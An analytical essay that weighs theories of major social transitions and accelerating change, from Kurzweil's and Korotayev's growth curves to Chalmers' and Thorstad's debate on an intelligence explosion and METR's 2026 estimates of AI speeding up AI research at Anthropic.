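Three cases are a small sample, and researchers disagree about which transitions to count. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* (Nejad Kourki, 2025) counts six main transitions in the environmental scientist Carmel's study of the last 12,000 years. They run from forager bands to farming villages, small towns, city-states, kingdoms, empires and, more tentatively, a global network. The printing press and the steam engine, which mark one of Last's three transitions, don't mark any of these six.

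Such lists are easy to draw up in hindsight. The telegraph, radio and television were new information media, and nuclear fission was a new energy source, but Last doesn't assign a new level of organisation to any of them. Perhaps they were less important. But without a rule for deciding in advance which inventions count, nobody can tell whether the Internet will produce a new level, as Last thinks writing did, or will turn out to be another medium like television.

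The way researchers collect data can also create the appearance of steady ascent. Carmel records only the largest society at each time and deliberately ignores periods of decline, so the series can only rise, whatever happened to the typical society. Yet for about two thousand years after the first Persian empire, the largest states hovered between 10 million and 100 million people. Someone living midway through that period would have had little reason to expect a further leap.

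Defenders have a decent reply to the complaint about sample size. According to Last, farming began independently in seven places, and similar changes followed in much the same order. Several of those regions later developed large states and record-keeping. This is close to a repeated experiment, and it suggests that the farming transition was more than a lucky accident. Industrialisation, however, spread from a single centre, so the evidence is strongest for farming, the transition that least resembles the present.

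They can also explain the upward direction without giving history a purpose. Larger and better coordinated groups often defeat or absorb smaller ones, so groups can grow even if nobody intends it. Last's theory includes this kind of selection between groups, which seems a much sounder basis for the argument than attractors. It works less well for the next step than for the earlier ones, because a society that includes everybody would have no rivals, unlike the kingdoms of the past. Competition between groups could therefore produce larger blocs but stop when two or three remain. Shared dangers or the benefits of trade might unite those blocs, but these are different mechanisms, and the past transitions provide less evidence for them.

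### Can a society become an individual?

Biologists set stricter requirements for a new level. In an evolutionary transition in individuality, organisms that used to reproduce independently become parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this from another kind of major transition, the appearance of a new system of inheritance. Language and culture are plausible examples of such a system. The idea that human society is also becoming a new individual is far more controversial, and the paper describes the field as "largely speculative".

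Carmel argues in favour using three criteria drawn from the evolution of multicellular organisms and insect colonies. The first is size, which has grown from hundreds of people to more than a billion in a single state. The second is specialisation. Early societies had two to four roles, ancient Egypt had more than sixty, the Roman Empire had several hundred, and a recent American list has 5,412. The third is inseparability, which means that members cannot leave and survive on their own. A few hunter-gatherers could leave and, with luck, found a new band, but a few modern city-dwellers would struggle to do so. Carmel thinks inseparability has been nearly complete since the Mesopotamian city-states, though he concedes that a lack of data makes it impossible to quantify.

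Nejad Kourki accepts much of this description but denies the conclusion. In his view, people can depend on one another completely without their society becoming something that reproduces. He builds on an argument by the biologist Daniel McShea that natural selection can favour groups that last longer, grow larger, or leave more offspring, but that only selection for offspring produces the intricate adaptations found in organisms. States mostly last or grow rather than reproduce. Greek cities did found daughter cities, but selection for offspring needs a population of parents and offspring over many generations. McShea also notes that cells tend to become simpler as the organism takes over their functions, and he sees little sign of this happening to people.

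Last could answer that his theory needs only a new level of control, which is all that Turchin's definition requires. That is fair, and a society could end human life as we know it without having offspring. But selection among organisms explains why the cells of a body work together so well, and why bodies can suppress cells that multiply in ways that harm the others. Without a similar process among societies, there is no particular reason to expect a global level to be well integrated or to stay together under stress.

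In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) suggests that the missing reproduction could come from outside. His laboratory grew two strains of bacteria, one glowing red and the other green, in 60 wells of a plate. Every 48 hours, the researchers picked 30 of these communities and used each to start two new ones. When they picked at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they picked the communities closest to an even mixture, mixed communities persisted. The bacteria had no built-in tendency to cooperate, but the plate and the researchers made each community behave like an individual with offspring, so selection among communities outweighed selection among cells.

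Rainey thinks that something similar could happen to people and AI. Children already inherit their parents' genes. Suppose society required everyone to carry an AI device, and each child's device received a copy of the algorithms on the parents' devices. If some pairings of person and machine led to more children than others, selection would act on the pair. Over time, the partners would come to depend on each other, until the requirement was no longer necessary. Rainey thinks such a transition would be easy to achieve and worries that somebody might engineer it with bad intentions.

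Even a successful pairing of this kind might not form a single mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, points out that a combination of human and AI could have some properties of an evolutionary individual but still need further organisation to become a cognitive individual. A lichen, for example, is a close partnership between a fungus and an alga, but it is not generally thought to have a mind.

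Time is probably the larger obstacle. Rainey's bacteria went through 35 rounds of selection in ten weeks, but 35 human generations would take most of a millennium. AI systems change substantially within months, so a child would be unlikely to keep the parents' algorithms long enough to pass them on. If people and machines do combine into something new in the near future, the people and companies that build the machines will probably shape it much more than natural selection will.

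## Accelerating change and the dates drawn from it

Comparing past transitions doesn't give a date for the next one. Writers who name a year usually extend a curve drawn through past data. They can choose a threshold, such as the computing power of a human brain, and work out when the curve will cross it, or they can look for a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date and use that date. Kurzweil uses thresholds, although his best-known charts fit the second kind of curve much better.

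### Kurzweil's law and the six epochs

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. Each stage produces better methods, which the next stage uses, so progress grows exponentially. As a technology like computing becomes cheaper, people also spend more on improving it, and the exponential rate goes up. Any single technique eventually reaches its limits, but he expects a new one to take over, as happened when computing moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

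He estimates that the rate of "paradigm shifts", or changes in basic technical approach, doubles every ten years. He therefore claims that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. If you count each decade at the rate reached by its end, the first is worth 20 years, the second 40 and the tenth 10,240, and all ten add up to 20,460. A smoothly rising rate gives closer to 15,000. The arithmetic is fine, but the meaning of a "year of progress" is much less clear.

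Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, fits the law into a history of the universe with six epochs, according to where information resides:

1. **Physics and chemistry:** in the structure of atoms and molecules.
2. **Biology:** in DNA.
3. **Brains:** in patterns of neural activity.
4. **Technology:** in the designs of hardware and software.
5. **Merger:** in a combination of human intelligence and technology. The singularity begins here.
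6. **The universe wakes up:** in matter and energy across the cosmos, which intelligence from Earth reorganises for computation.

Each epoch uses the products of the previous one, as when DNA gave rise to brains and brains invented technology. The first four epochs describe the past and the last two are forecasts, so the scheme assumes that the pattern will continue, though it seems to show this.

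For his dates, Kurzweil needs something he can measure, and he chooses the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. His simplest model says that computing power is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows in proportion to computing power. That gives exponential growth. Adding exponentially growing investment makes it double exponential, and he fits the twentieth-century data with

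calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

He estimates a brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second (100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second per connection). The curve reaches that capacity around 2023 and the capacity of ten billion brains around 2049.

Errors in the threshold matter little with this method, because the curve is so steep that being wrong about the brain by a factor of 100 moves the date by only about six years. But the curve measures hardware, and Kurzweil agrees that hardware isn't enough for intelligence. His headline forecasts, quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), are an AI that can do everything a human can by 2029 and a billionfold increase in human intelligence by 2045. These forecasts also depend on assumptions about software and what people will do with it.

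### Three kinds of growth

| Curve | Rate of growth | Formula | Doubling time | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | dy/dt = ry | y = y₀e^(rt) | Constant | Always finite |
| Hyperbolic | dy/dt = y²/C | y = C/(t* − t) | Halves with each doubling | Infinite at t* |
| Logistic | dy/dt = ry(1 − y/M) | y = M/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))) | Nearly constant, then longer | Levels off at M |

Here y₀ is the starting value, r the initial growth rate, C a constant, M the ceiling and t₀ the logistic curve's midpoint. Exponential growth is like the growth of savings at a fixed interest rate, while in hyperbolic growth the interest rate rises with the balance.

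No point on an exponential curve marks a special date. Kurzweil writes that technology is approaching the "knee of the curve", where growth becomes explosive. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) objects that exponentials don't have knees. The apparent bend moves if you change the vertical scale, and on a logarithmic scale the curve is a straight line.

A hyperbola does have a special date. Suppose one major shift occurs in year 0, the next comes 1,000 years later, the one after that 500 years later, then 250, and so on. The gaps add up as follows:

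1,000 + 500 + 250 + 125 + … = 2,000

At each shift, the wait for the next one is half the time remaining, so infinitely many shifts fit into 2,000 years. With x years left, the gap is x/2, and the rate is 2/x shifts per year. Since x = t* − t, this is the hyperbola y = C/(t* − t) with C = 2 and t* = 2000. Anyone with a list of dated shifts can reverse the calculation by working out the rate at each shift and finding the t* that fits best.

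This also explains much of the confusion between the words "exponential" and "hyperbolic". Each gap between events is shorter than the last by a constant factor, so the pattern is exponential when measured by the number of events and hyperbolic when measured in years.

### Fitting billions of years

*The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018), a re-analysis in the *Journal of Big History*, does this for two lists. Theodore Modis, the physicist who criticised Chaisson's complexity measure, compiled the first list, which Kurzweil used in his book. Its entries include the first flowering plants, the first orangutan, the invention of zero and the steam engine. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled the second.

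| | Modis–Kurzweil | Panov |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 27 | 20 |
| First event | Origin of the Milky Way | Origin of life |
| Last event | Internet and human genome, about 1995 | Collapse of the Communist bloc, 1991 |
| Best fit (shifts per year) | 2.054/(2029 − t)^1.003 | 1.886/(2027 − t)^1.01 |
| Share of variation explained (R²) | 99.89% | 99.91% |

Both exponents are almost exactly 1, so both curves are nearly pure hyperbolas. Both constants are close to the 2 in the example above. The first formula gives about one shift per century around 1829 and about one per millennium around the year 29. Korotayev points out that Kurzweil called this pattern exponential without noticing that his chart showed a hyperbola.

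Modis and Panov worked independently, with no common sources. They gave more or less the same name and date to only one event, the origin of life. Korotayev had doubted such lists and still has complaints about them, but the agreement between the two persuaded him that the pattern was real.

He nevertheless doesn't expect a singularity in 2029, because a similar formula for world population stopped fitting about half a century before the date it gave. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues found that population had followed a hyperbola since the year 1, with t* on Friday, 13 November 2026. Korotayev's rounded version, 215 billion/(2027 − t), gives 3.8 billion people for 1970, which is about right, and 31 billion for 2020, when there were fewer than 8 billion. Population had started to leave the curve in the early 1970s. Korotayev thinks the pace of major shifts has likewise already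 begun to slow, and that t* roughly marks an inflection point, where acceleration gives way to deceleration.

Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, reads the same curve differently and expects a global "polyfurcation", a branching into several possible futures, around the middle of this century. Korotayev replies that the calculations don't point to mid-century, since Panov's own date was 2004. He is right about the date, but the formula doesn't support a slowdown either. Its reaching infinity at that date shows only that it must fail by then, and slower growth is one of several things that could follow.

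The date is also much less certain than the fit suggests. Panov and Korotayev used essentially the same events and got dates 23 years apart. Ancient events can't narrow the date down, because moving t* by 20 years changes its distance from the origin of life by only one part in 200 million. The date therefore depends almost entirely on the last few events. With the constant from the first formula, Modis's gap from 1900 to 1950 puts the singularity in 2003, and his next gap, from 1950 to 1995, puts it in 2042.

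### Who chooses the events?

One objection is that the analyst decides what counts as a major event. Kurzweil replies that fifteen lists, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, show the same trend. Modis, who put most of this material together, is less confident. He says that only twelve of his fifteen timelines were independent. One came without dates, so he added them, and another consisted of his own guesses. He also averaged the dates of clustered events, which dated the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs about 11 million years too late.

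Independent lists can share a bias, too. Many of the labels on Kurzweil's chart are successively narrower groups to which humans belong: class Mammalia, primates, superfamily Hominoidea, family Hominidae, genus *Homo*, *Homo sapiens*. Narrower groups tend to be more recent because they sit inside larger ones. A chart that traced a modern beetle's ancestry in the same way would probably also show change accelerating towards the present.

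Another problem is that recent events are easier to remember, and fewer stand out the further back you look. Someone told Modis that Facebook belonged on his list because it was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether anybody would think so in a thousand years. Modis suggests that this bias in memory could explain the whole pattern, in which case there may have been no acceleration.

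The remarkable fit doesn't rule this out. Korotayev compares the gap between events with the time left until t*, but each gap is part of that time, so the two are bound to be related. Every milestone on Modis's list is between about a quarter and two-thirds as far from 2029 as the one before. Any list with this spacing gives a rate between roughly 1.3/x and 3/x, where x is the time left, and over eight powers of ten that looks very much like a single hyperbola. Fading memory could easily produce a list with this spacing.

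Old lists of great events would provide a better test. A list compiled in 1800 should give a singularity soon after 1800 if the apparent acceleration is an effect of memory, and a date much closer to Korotayev's if the acceleration is real.

World population and economic output are better evidence, because nobody chooses them from a list of memorable events. The essay *1960* argues that a Roman, a Victorian or a Soviet economist who extrapolated economic growth would also have arrived at the early twenty-first century. Early figures are rough reconstructions, so the agreement may be less exact than it sounds. But Korotayev describes a plausible mechanism, in which more people produce more inventions, and inventions allow more people to live. This is a version of the loop between tools and intelligence, and it can produce hyperbolic growth. Of the hyperbolic trends, this one has the best support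 but has also most clearly ended, because the loop stopped producing such growth when people in richer societies began to have fewer children.

### Could it be an S-curve?

Modis thinks that all natural growth follows S-curves, and that people call it exponential when they see only the beginning. If a logistic process has reached a fraction *p* of its ceiling, the matching exponential is higher by p/(1 − p):

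| Share of ceiling reached | Excess of the exponential |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 13% | 15% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 100% |

At 5%, ordinary noise in the data could hide the difference. A record of exponential growth is therefore weak evidence that the growth will continue, but it isn't evidence that the growth will stop soon.

Modis tries to estimate the remaining growth by arguing that a process doesn't seriously affect society until it has reached roughly 10% of its ceiling. If technology has just begun to transform society, it should then grow only about 7 to 14 times further, which is far too little for a singularity. He supports the 10% figure partly by analogy with tree seedlings, which rabbits can still eat when the seedlings are less than a tenth of their final height. But the ceiling itself is in dispute, and there's no particular reason to expect the same proportion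 to hold for computing.

Kurzweil accepts that each technique follows an S-curve but expects new techniques to keep replacing old ones. Modis answers that the successive S-curves together form a larger S-curve. In his model, the smaller curves get shorter as the large one nears its ceiling, so if product names change three times as often as they used to, the underlying technology is about 87% exhausted. Kurzweil would take the same quick turnover as a sign of acceleration.

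Modis's forecasts show how hard it is to predict when growth will level off. He expected Internet use outside the United States and the European Union to stall for about a decade at 33% of the population, but more than two-thirds of the world's people are now online. In 2012 he thought that the number of transistors on a processor, then a few billion at most, would grow less than eightfold before levelling off. Blackwell, an AI processor that Nvidia announced in 2024, has 208 billion on two joined pieces of silicon. His first example of a nearly completed S-curve was American oil production, which fracking later raised to record levels. These cases support Kurzweil's view that new techniques can extend a trend, at least for a while.

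Modis did better with his milestones. He assumed that each is equally important and that importance equals the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. He then fitted two curves to the change per milestone:

| Next milestones | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |

Because the exponential grows with the number of events, it behaves like a hyperbola in calendar time. It predicts a milestone every six days by 2022 and infinite change less than a year later. Looking back after twenty years, Modis reports in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that none of the exponential's first three predicted milestones had appeared. He thinks the next milestone predicted by the logistic might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

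The exponential has clearly failed, but that does little to confirm the logistic. Someone compiling a list today could reasonably include AI systems that converse and write software, and would probably date them to the early 2020s, a decade earlier than the logistic predicts. Modis also infers from the logistic's symmetry that the universe will end in about 15 billion years. His 28 milestones (the 27 that Korotayev used, plus the Big Bang) seem too few to support that conclusion.

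He also argues that society restrains runaway trends without anyone planning it. American road deaths, for example, stayed near 24 per 100,000 people a year for decades while the number of cars kept growing. But people had decades to react to road deaths, and they might have less time with a technology that improves itself.

### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves raised a different objection in a 2011 article. They argued that the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised the knowledge and the more complicated the theories they need to make further progress. Kling, in *The Complexity Brake*, quotes the passage in which they apply this to the brain, where evolution has shaped each structure for a particular job, whereas a computer's transistors are nearly all alike.

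AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out the argument step by step. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and there are three ways to get the software:

- Scientists could come to understand the brain in detail, but they have barely begun, and discoveries arrive irregularly.
- They could copy a brain from scans, but they would still need to know how its parts behave.
- They could build something equivalent from scratch, but AI research was far from this and didn't seem to be speeding up exponentially.

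Allen therefore thought human-level AI unlikely by 2045.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complains that Allen cites only the 2001 essay and ignores the replies to critics in the 2005 book. One of the book's examples is the human genome. In 1990 biochemists had spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, and many thought the rest would take a century, but the project finished within its planned fifteen years. This is a good answer to people who extrapolate in a straight line, but not a very good one to Allen, because reading DNA is a repetitive task that faster machines can speed up directly. Allen's complexity brake should apply to finding out what all the genes do, which biologists are still working on.

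AI Impacts also sees a weakness in Allen's argument. He gives no comparable measures of progress, and knowing that research is slow and has far to go doesn't tell you whether it will reach its goal by a particular year. The third route has since moved much faster than he expected. Researchers got capable systems by training large neural networks on huge amounts of data, without first working out how the brain thinks. The complexity brake may still slow neuroscience, and perhaps attempts to understand these networks, but it proved a poor guide to how quickly people could build them.

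### What the economy shows so far

If technology is transforming society at an accelerating rate, economic output should eventually reflect it. Econlib (2005) proposed checking whether output per person in 2025 was more than five times its 2005 level, in which case growth would have outpaced problems such as the national debt. That would have required growth of 8.4% a year for twenty years, but American output per person rose by roughly 30% in total over that period.

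Modis's forecast for the economy hasn't done well either. By one statistical measure, a logistic curve fitted the history of American GDP about three times better than an exponential, and he concluded that growth would gradually slow from 2013. Since then growth has averaged a little over 2% a year, no slower than in the decade before, though it hasn't accelerated sharply.

Computing can progress rapidly while output grows slowly, because an economy also depends on things that computers don't make much cheaper, such as housing and personal care. A trend in chips therefore can't be treated as a trend in society as a whole. If the earlier hyperbolic growth came from more people having more ideas, it could return if machines took over inventing, since factories can make computers much faster than families can raise children.

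## Machines that improve themselves

Machines that took over inventing could also take over the design of machines. This would start the intelligence explosion Good described, in which each step would require less human involvement than the one before. Philosophers argued about this for years with hardly any data. Since November 2026, at least one measurement has been available from inside a company that builds the machines.

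### From AI to AI++

Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, set out the argument in 2010 in a form that shows critics exactly what they have to deny. He defines three levels of machine intelligence:

- **AI** is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- **AI+** is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- **AI++** is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

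The argument has three premises:

1. Sooner or later, somebody will create AI.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow.

If all three are true, superintelligence is on its way.

Chalmers allows centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step. He adds the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps an intelligent system from using its ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or lack of interest. He keeps this definition narrow because if anything that prevents superintelligence counted as a defeater, the conclusion would be almost trivial.

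Chalmers has two main reasons to expect AI at all. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, which lets him set aside whether such a machine would be conscious.

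The step from AI to AI+ depends on engineers having reached AI by an "extendible" method, meaning one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain into a computer has a similar limit, because beyond some point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. Researchers could still run the copy faster or experiment on it. A learning algorithm is extendible, since a better algorithm or a longer training run will probably give a better system. Today's AI comes from machine learning, so the premise that AI will come from an extendible method looks more plausible now than it did in 2010.

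The step to AI++ makes Good's argument explicit. Suppose the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its creator, and each machine creates another that is 10% more intelligent than itself. After 49 generations, the latest machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original creator. The argument requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

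He sees how the thesis could fail. A 10% gain might lead to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, which would total only about 21% even over endless generations. But it would be enough for the thesis to hold for one kind of machine over a hundred generations or so.

The argument also does not depend on intelligence being a single quantity. It applies to any ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, as long as the abilities people care about rise along with it. This makes the argument more robust, but how much those other abilities would improve is an open question. For example, programs that write better programs might improve very fast without becoming any wiser.

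### How the exponent changes everything

A simple equation shows what is at stake in the proportionality thesis:

dI/dt = k·I^p

Here *I* is intelligence, *k* is the productivity of research, and *p* is how strongly the present level of intelligence affects the speed of improvement. If *I* and *k* both start at 1, three values of *p* give three very different histories:

| Time | p = 0.5: I = (1 + t/2)² | p = 1: I = e^t | p = 2: I = 1/(1 − t) |
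|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | Infinite |
| 10 | 36 | 22,026 | No value |

With p = 0.5, intelligence keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. With p = 1, growth is exponential. With p = 2, growth is hyperbolic and intelligence reaches infinity at t = 1. Physical limits would take effect before then, though possibly at a level far above ours.

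Any exponent *p* above 1, not just 2, gives infinity at a finite time, 1/(p − 1), so p = 1.1 gets there at t = 10. Measuring *p* is difficult because the curves start out nearly the same. At t = 1, exponents of 0.9, 1 and 1.1 give 2.59, 2.72 and 2.87. By t = 10, they give 1,024, 22,026 and infinity.

Increasing speed can also produce this effect. Chalmers imagines machines that need two years of their own working time to design successors that are twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The first machines take two calendar years, their successors take one, and the next generation takes six months. Because the time halves with each generation, infinitely many generations fit into four years.

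### The case against explosive growth

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants that machines may approach human intelligence. He disputes the claim that a long period of exponential or hyperbolic growth will follow, ending with machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence and that four considerations make it harder to believe.

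One obstacle to self-improvement is that ideas get harder to find, which would slow machines as well as people. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, chip makers kept up Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts about every two years, but the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold.

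The chip example still leaves room for accelerating progress. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times in that period, so each doubling took only about 14% more research effort than the one before. If every doubling of computing power made machine researchers more than 14% more productive, their productivity would grow faster than the difficulty of the research, and the doublings would speed up. Drug research looks much less favorable to such a speedup. Nobody knows in advance whether AI research will be more like chip research or drug research.

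Thorstad also disputes this answer's assumption that ability rises substantially with computing power. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved at best linearly. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent over that period.

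Whether progress looks straight or exponential depends partly on the scale used to measure it. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a straight line in Elo points is exponential growth in the odds. Chalmers noted that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument works, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. To choose between such measures, we have to ask what the extra intelligence lets a machine do, and the relevant task here is research.

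Thorstad's other two points concern bottlenecks and physical limits. If nine-tenths of a process can run as fast as you like and the remaining tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Mining materials, building chip factories and generating electricity all take time. Transistors are also approaching the size of atoms, and packing more of them together makes overheating harder to avoid. These limits are real, but we can't tell from them where growth would stop, and a tenfold speedup in research would still fit a decade's work into a year.

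Thorstad then examines the positive arguments for proportionality. Chalmers supported it by pointing out that Alan Turing differed only a little from an average human in design ability, yet Turing designed a computer and the average human designed nothing important. This is very weak evidence about growth over many generations. It is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

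The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more detailed model in *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the rate of improvement equals "optimisation power" (design effort, weighted by quality) divided by "recalcitrance" (the effort each unit of improvement takes). If effort grows in proportion to intelligence, I, and recalcitrance stays constant, the rate is proportional to I (p = 1). Bostrom also considers a case in which recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so that improvement gets easier as the machine becomes more intelligent. The rate is then proportional to I² (p = 2), and intelligence grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

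One of Bostrom's reasons for expecting recalcitrance to fall is that computers kept doubling in capacity under roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort wasn't constant, because sustaining Moore's law came to require eighteen times as much. He finds Bostrom's other reasons either plausible but too weak or little more than restatements of the hope that recalcitrance will fall. For example, he grants that a machine could learn from the whole Library of Congress, but points out that humanity has had that library all along without becoming superintelligent.

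Thorstad seems right that neither argument comes close to showing that *p* stays at 1 or above over many orders of magnitude. But that is far from showing that *p* is below 1, and most of his evidence comes from fields where the researchers were human and their number grew slowly.

### When harder ideas don't prevent an explosion

Growth can be hyperbolic even with diminishing returns, as Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu pointed out in a 2023 review of whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times faster than it does now. If AI could do nearly all human work, the economy could turn its output into more AI workers, which would produce more output and more ideas.

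In growth models of the kind they use, growth becomes hyperbolic above a threshold:

γ + λ/β > 1

Here γ is the percentage rise in output when everything that investment can expand grows by 1%. A 1% increase in research effort speeds up technological progress by λ%, and a 1% higher level of technology slows it by β%, because the easy ideas have already been found. A large β means that ideas quickly get harder to find.

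Suppose λ/β is a third, which is quite a severe case. While people do most of the work, investment can expand little except buildings and equipment, so γ might be 0.4. The sum is 0.73, and there is no explosion. If AI workers replaced almost all human labour and only land and natural resources stayed fixed, γ might rise to 0.9. The sum would be 1.23, and growth would be hyperbolic, even though ideas were getting harder to find just as fast.

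The threshold is much harder to reach without new hardware. If programs keep improving but the stock of computers is fixed, γ is zero and λ has to exceed β. Whether diminishing returns stop an explosion therefore depends on whether the machines can also build more of the chips and power stations they run on.

This defeats any claim that diminishing returns alone rule out an explosion, but it doesn't establish the claim Thorstad set out to deny. The models start with machines that can already do nearly all human work, so they don't explain how to get there. They also describe only economic output, which could grow by 30% a year without producing a mind that surpasses ours as far as ours surpasses a mouse's. If growth stayed at 30%, it would be exponential and very fast, but the growth rate would not be rising. Thorstad separates his target from weaker economic claims, which he considers contentious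 but worth taking seriously. Erdil and Besiroglu find explosive growth plausible but think high confidence in it would be premature.

### Measuring the speed-up

In early 2025, METR, which evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with open-source developers and found that AI tools made their tasks take 19% longer. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that developers from that group who joined a later trial took 18% less time with AI, though the margin of error included no effect. The later trial may have missed the largest gains because of which developers and tasks it included.

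People who use these tools report much larger gains. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent felt three times as fast but estimated that their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR has repeatedly warned about such self-reports. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used a staff survey to argue that automated research posed very little risk, METR (2026) replied that the survey provided little evidence either way.

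Code output is also an imperfect measure of research progress. After Anthropic reported that its staff were producing eight times as much code, METR (2026) estimated the effect on research. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, a standard economic model gives a gain of 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times, assuming the new code is as good as the old. These assumptions were Thomas Kwa's, and he notes that others at METR disagree.

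A more direct attempt came in November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing researchers and examining internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

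The main public evidence is a capability index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR also relied on evidence that outsiders cannot check, because Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

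Even so, the estimate surprised forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who already expected AI to transform research soon. In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) work out that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. (Eighty per cent of a doubling, on a logarithmic scale, is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

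A doubled pace also requires researchers to get far more than twice as much done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the result:

1. Capabilities depend on better software and on the computing power that goes into training. If each used to contribute half of the progress and only software has sped up, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
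2. Better software takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only the work increases, progress rises with its square root. The work then has to increase by a factor of four to nine.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, which pushes the figure to perhaps ten.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own gain at about twelve, close to Cotra's figure, though self-reports are weak evidence. This calculation offers some support to both sides. If it is roughly correct, AI has already sped up AI research substantially, but doubling the pace took something like ten times as much work, which is a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad described.

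Computing power may be more than a bottleneck and may account for much of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

Ten times the labour then gives about 3.5 times the progress, while ten times both labour and computing power gives ten times the progress. A company whose researchers suddenly get more done has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli argues that if Anthropic did this in proportion, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for *training* models, but experiments use computing power too. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how companies divide their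 computing power, which would help settle this.

AI progress has also sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best scores on its capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies started to build "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before they answer. In the growth equation, a new technique like this raises *k*, and growth continues at a higher but steady rate. Self-improvement requires *p* to be above 1, so that the rate keeps rising as the machines improve. A year of data from one company is hardly enough to distinguish a higher *k* from a *p* above 1.

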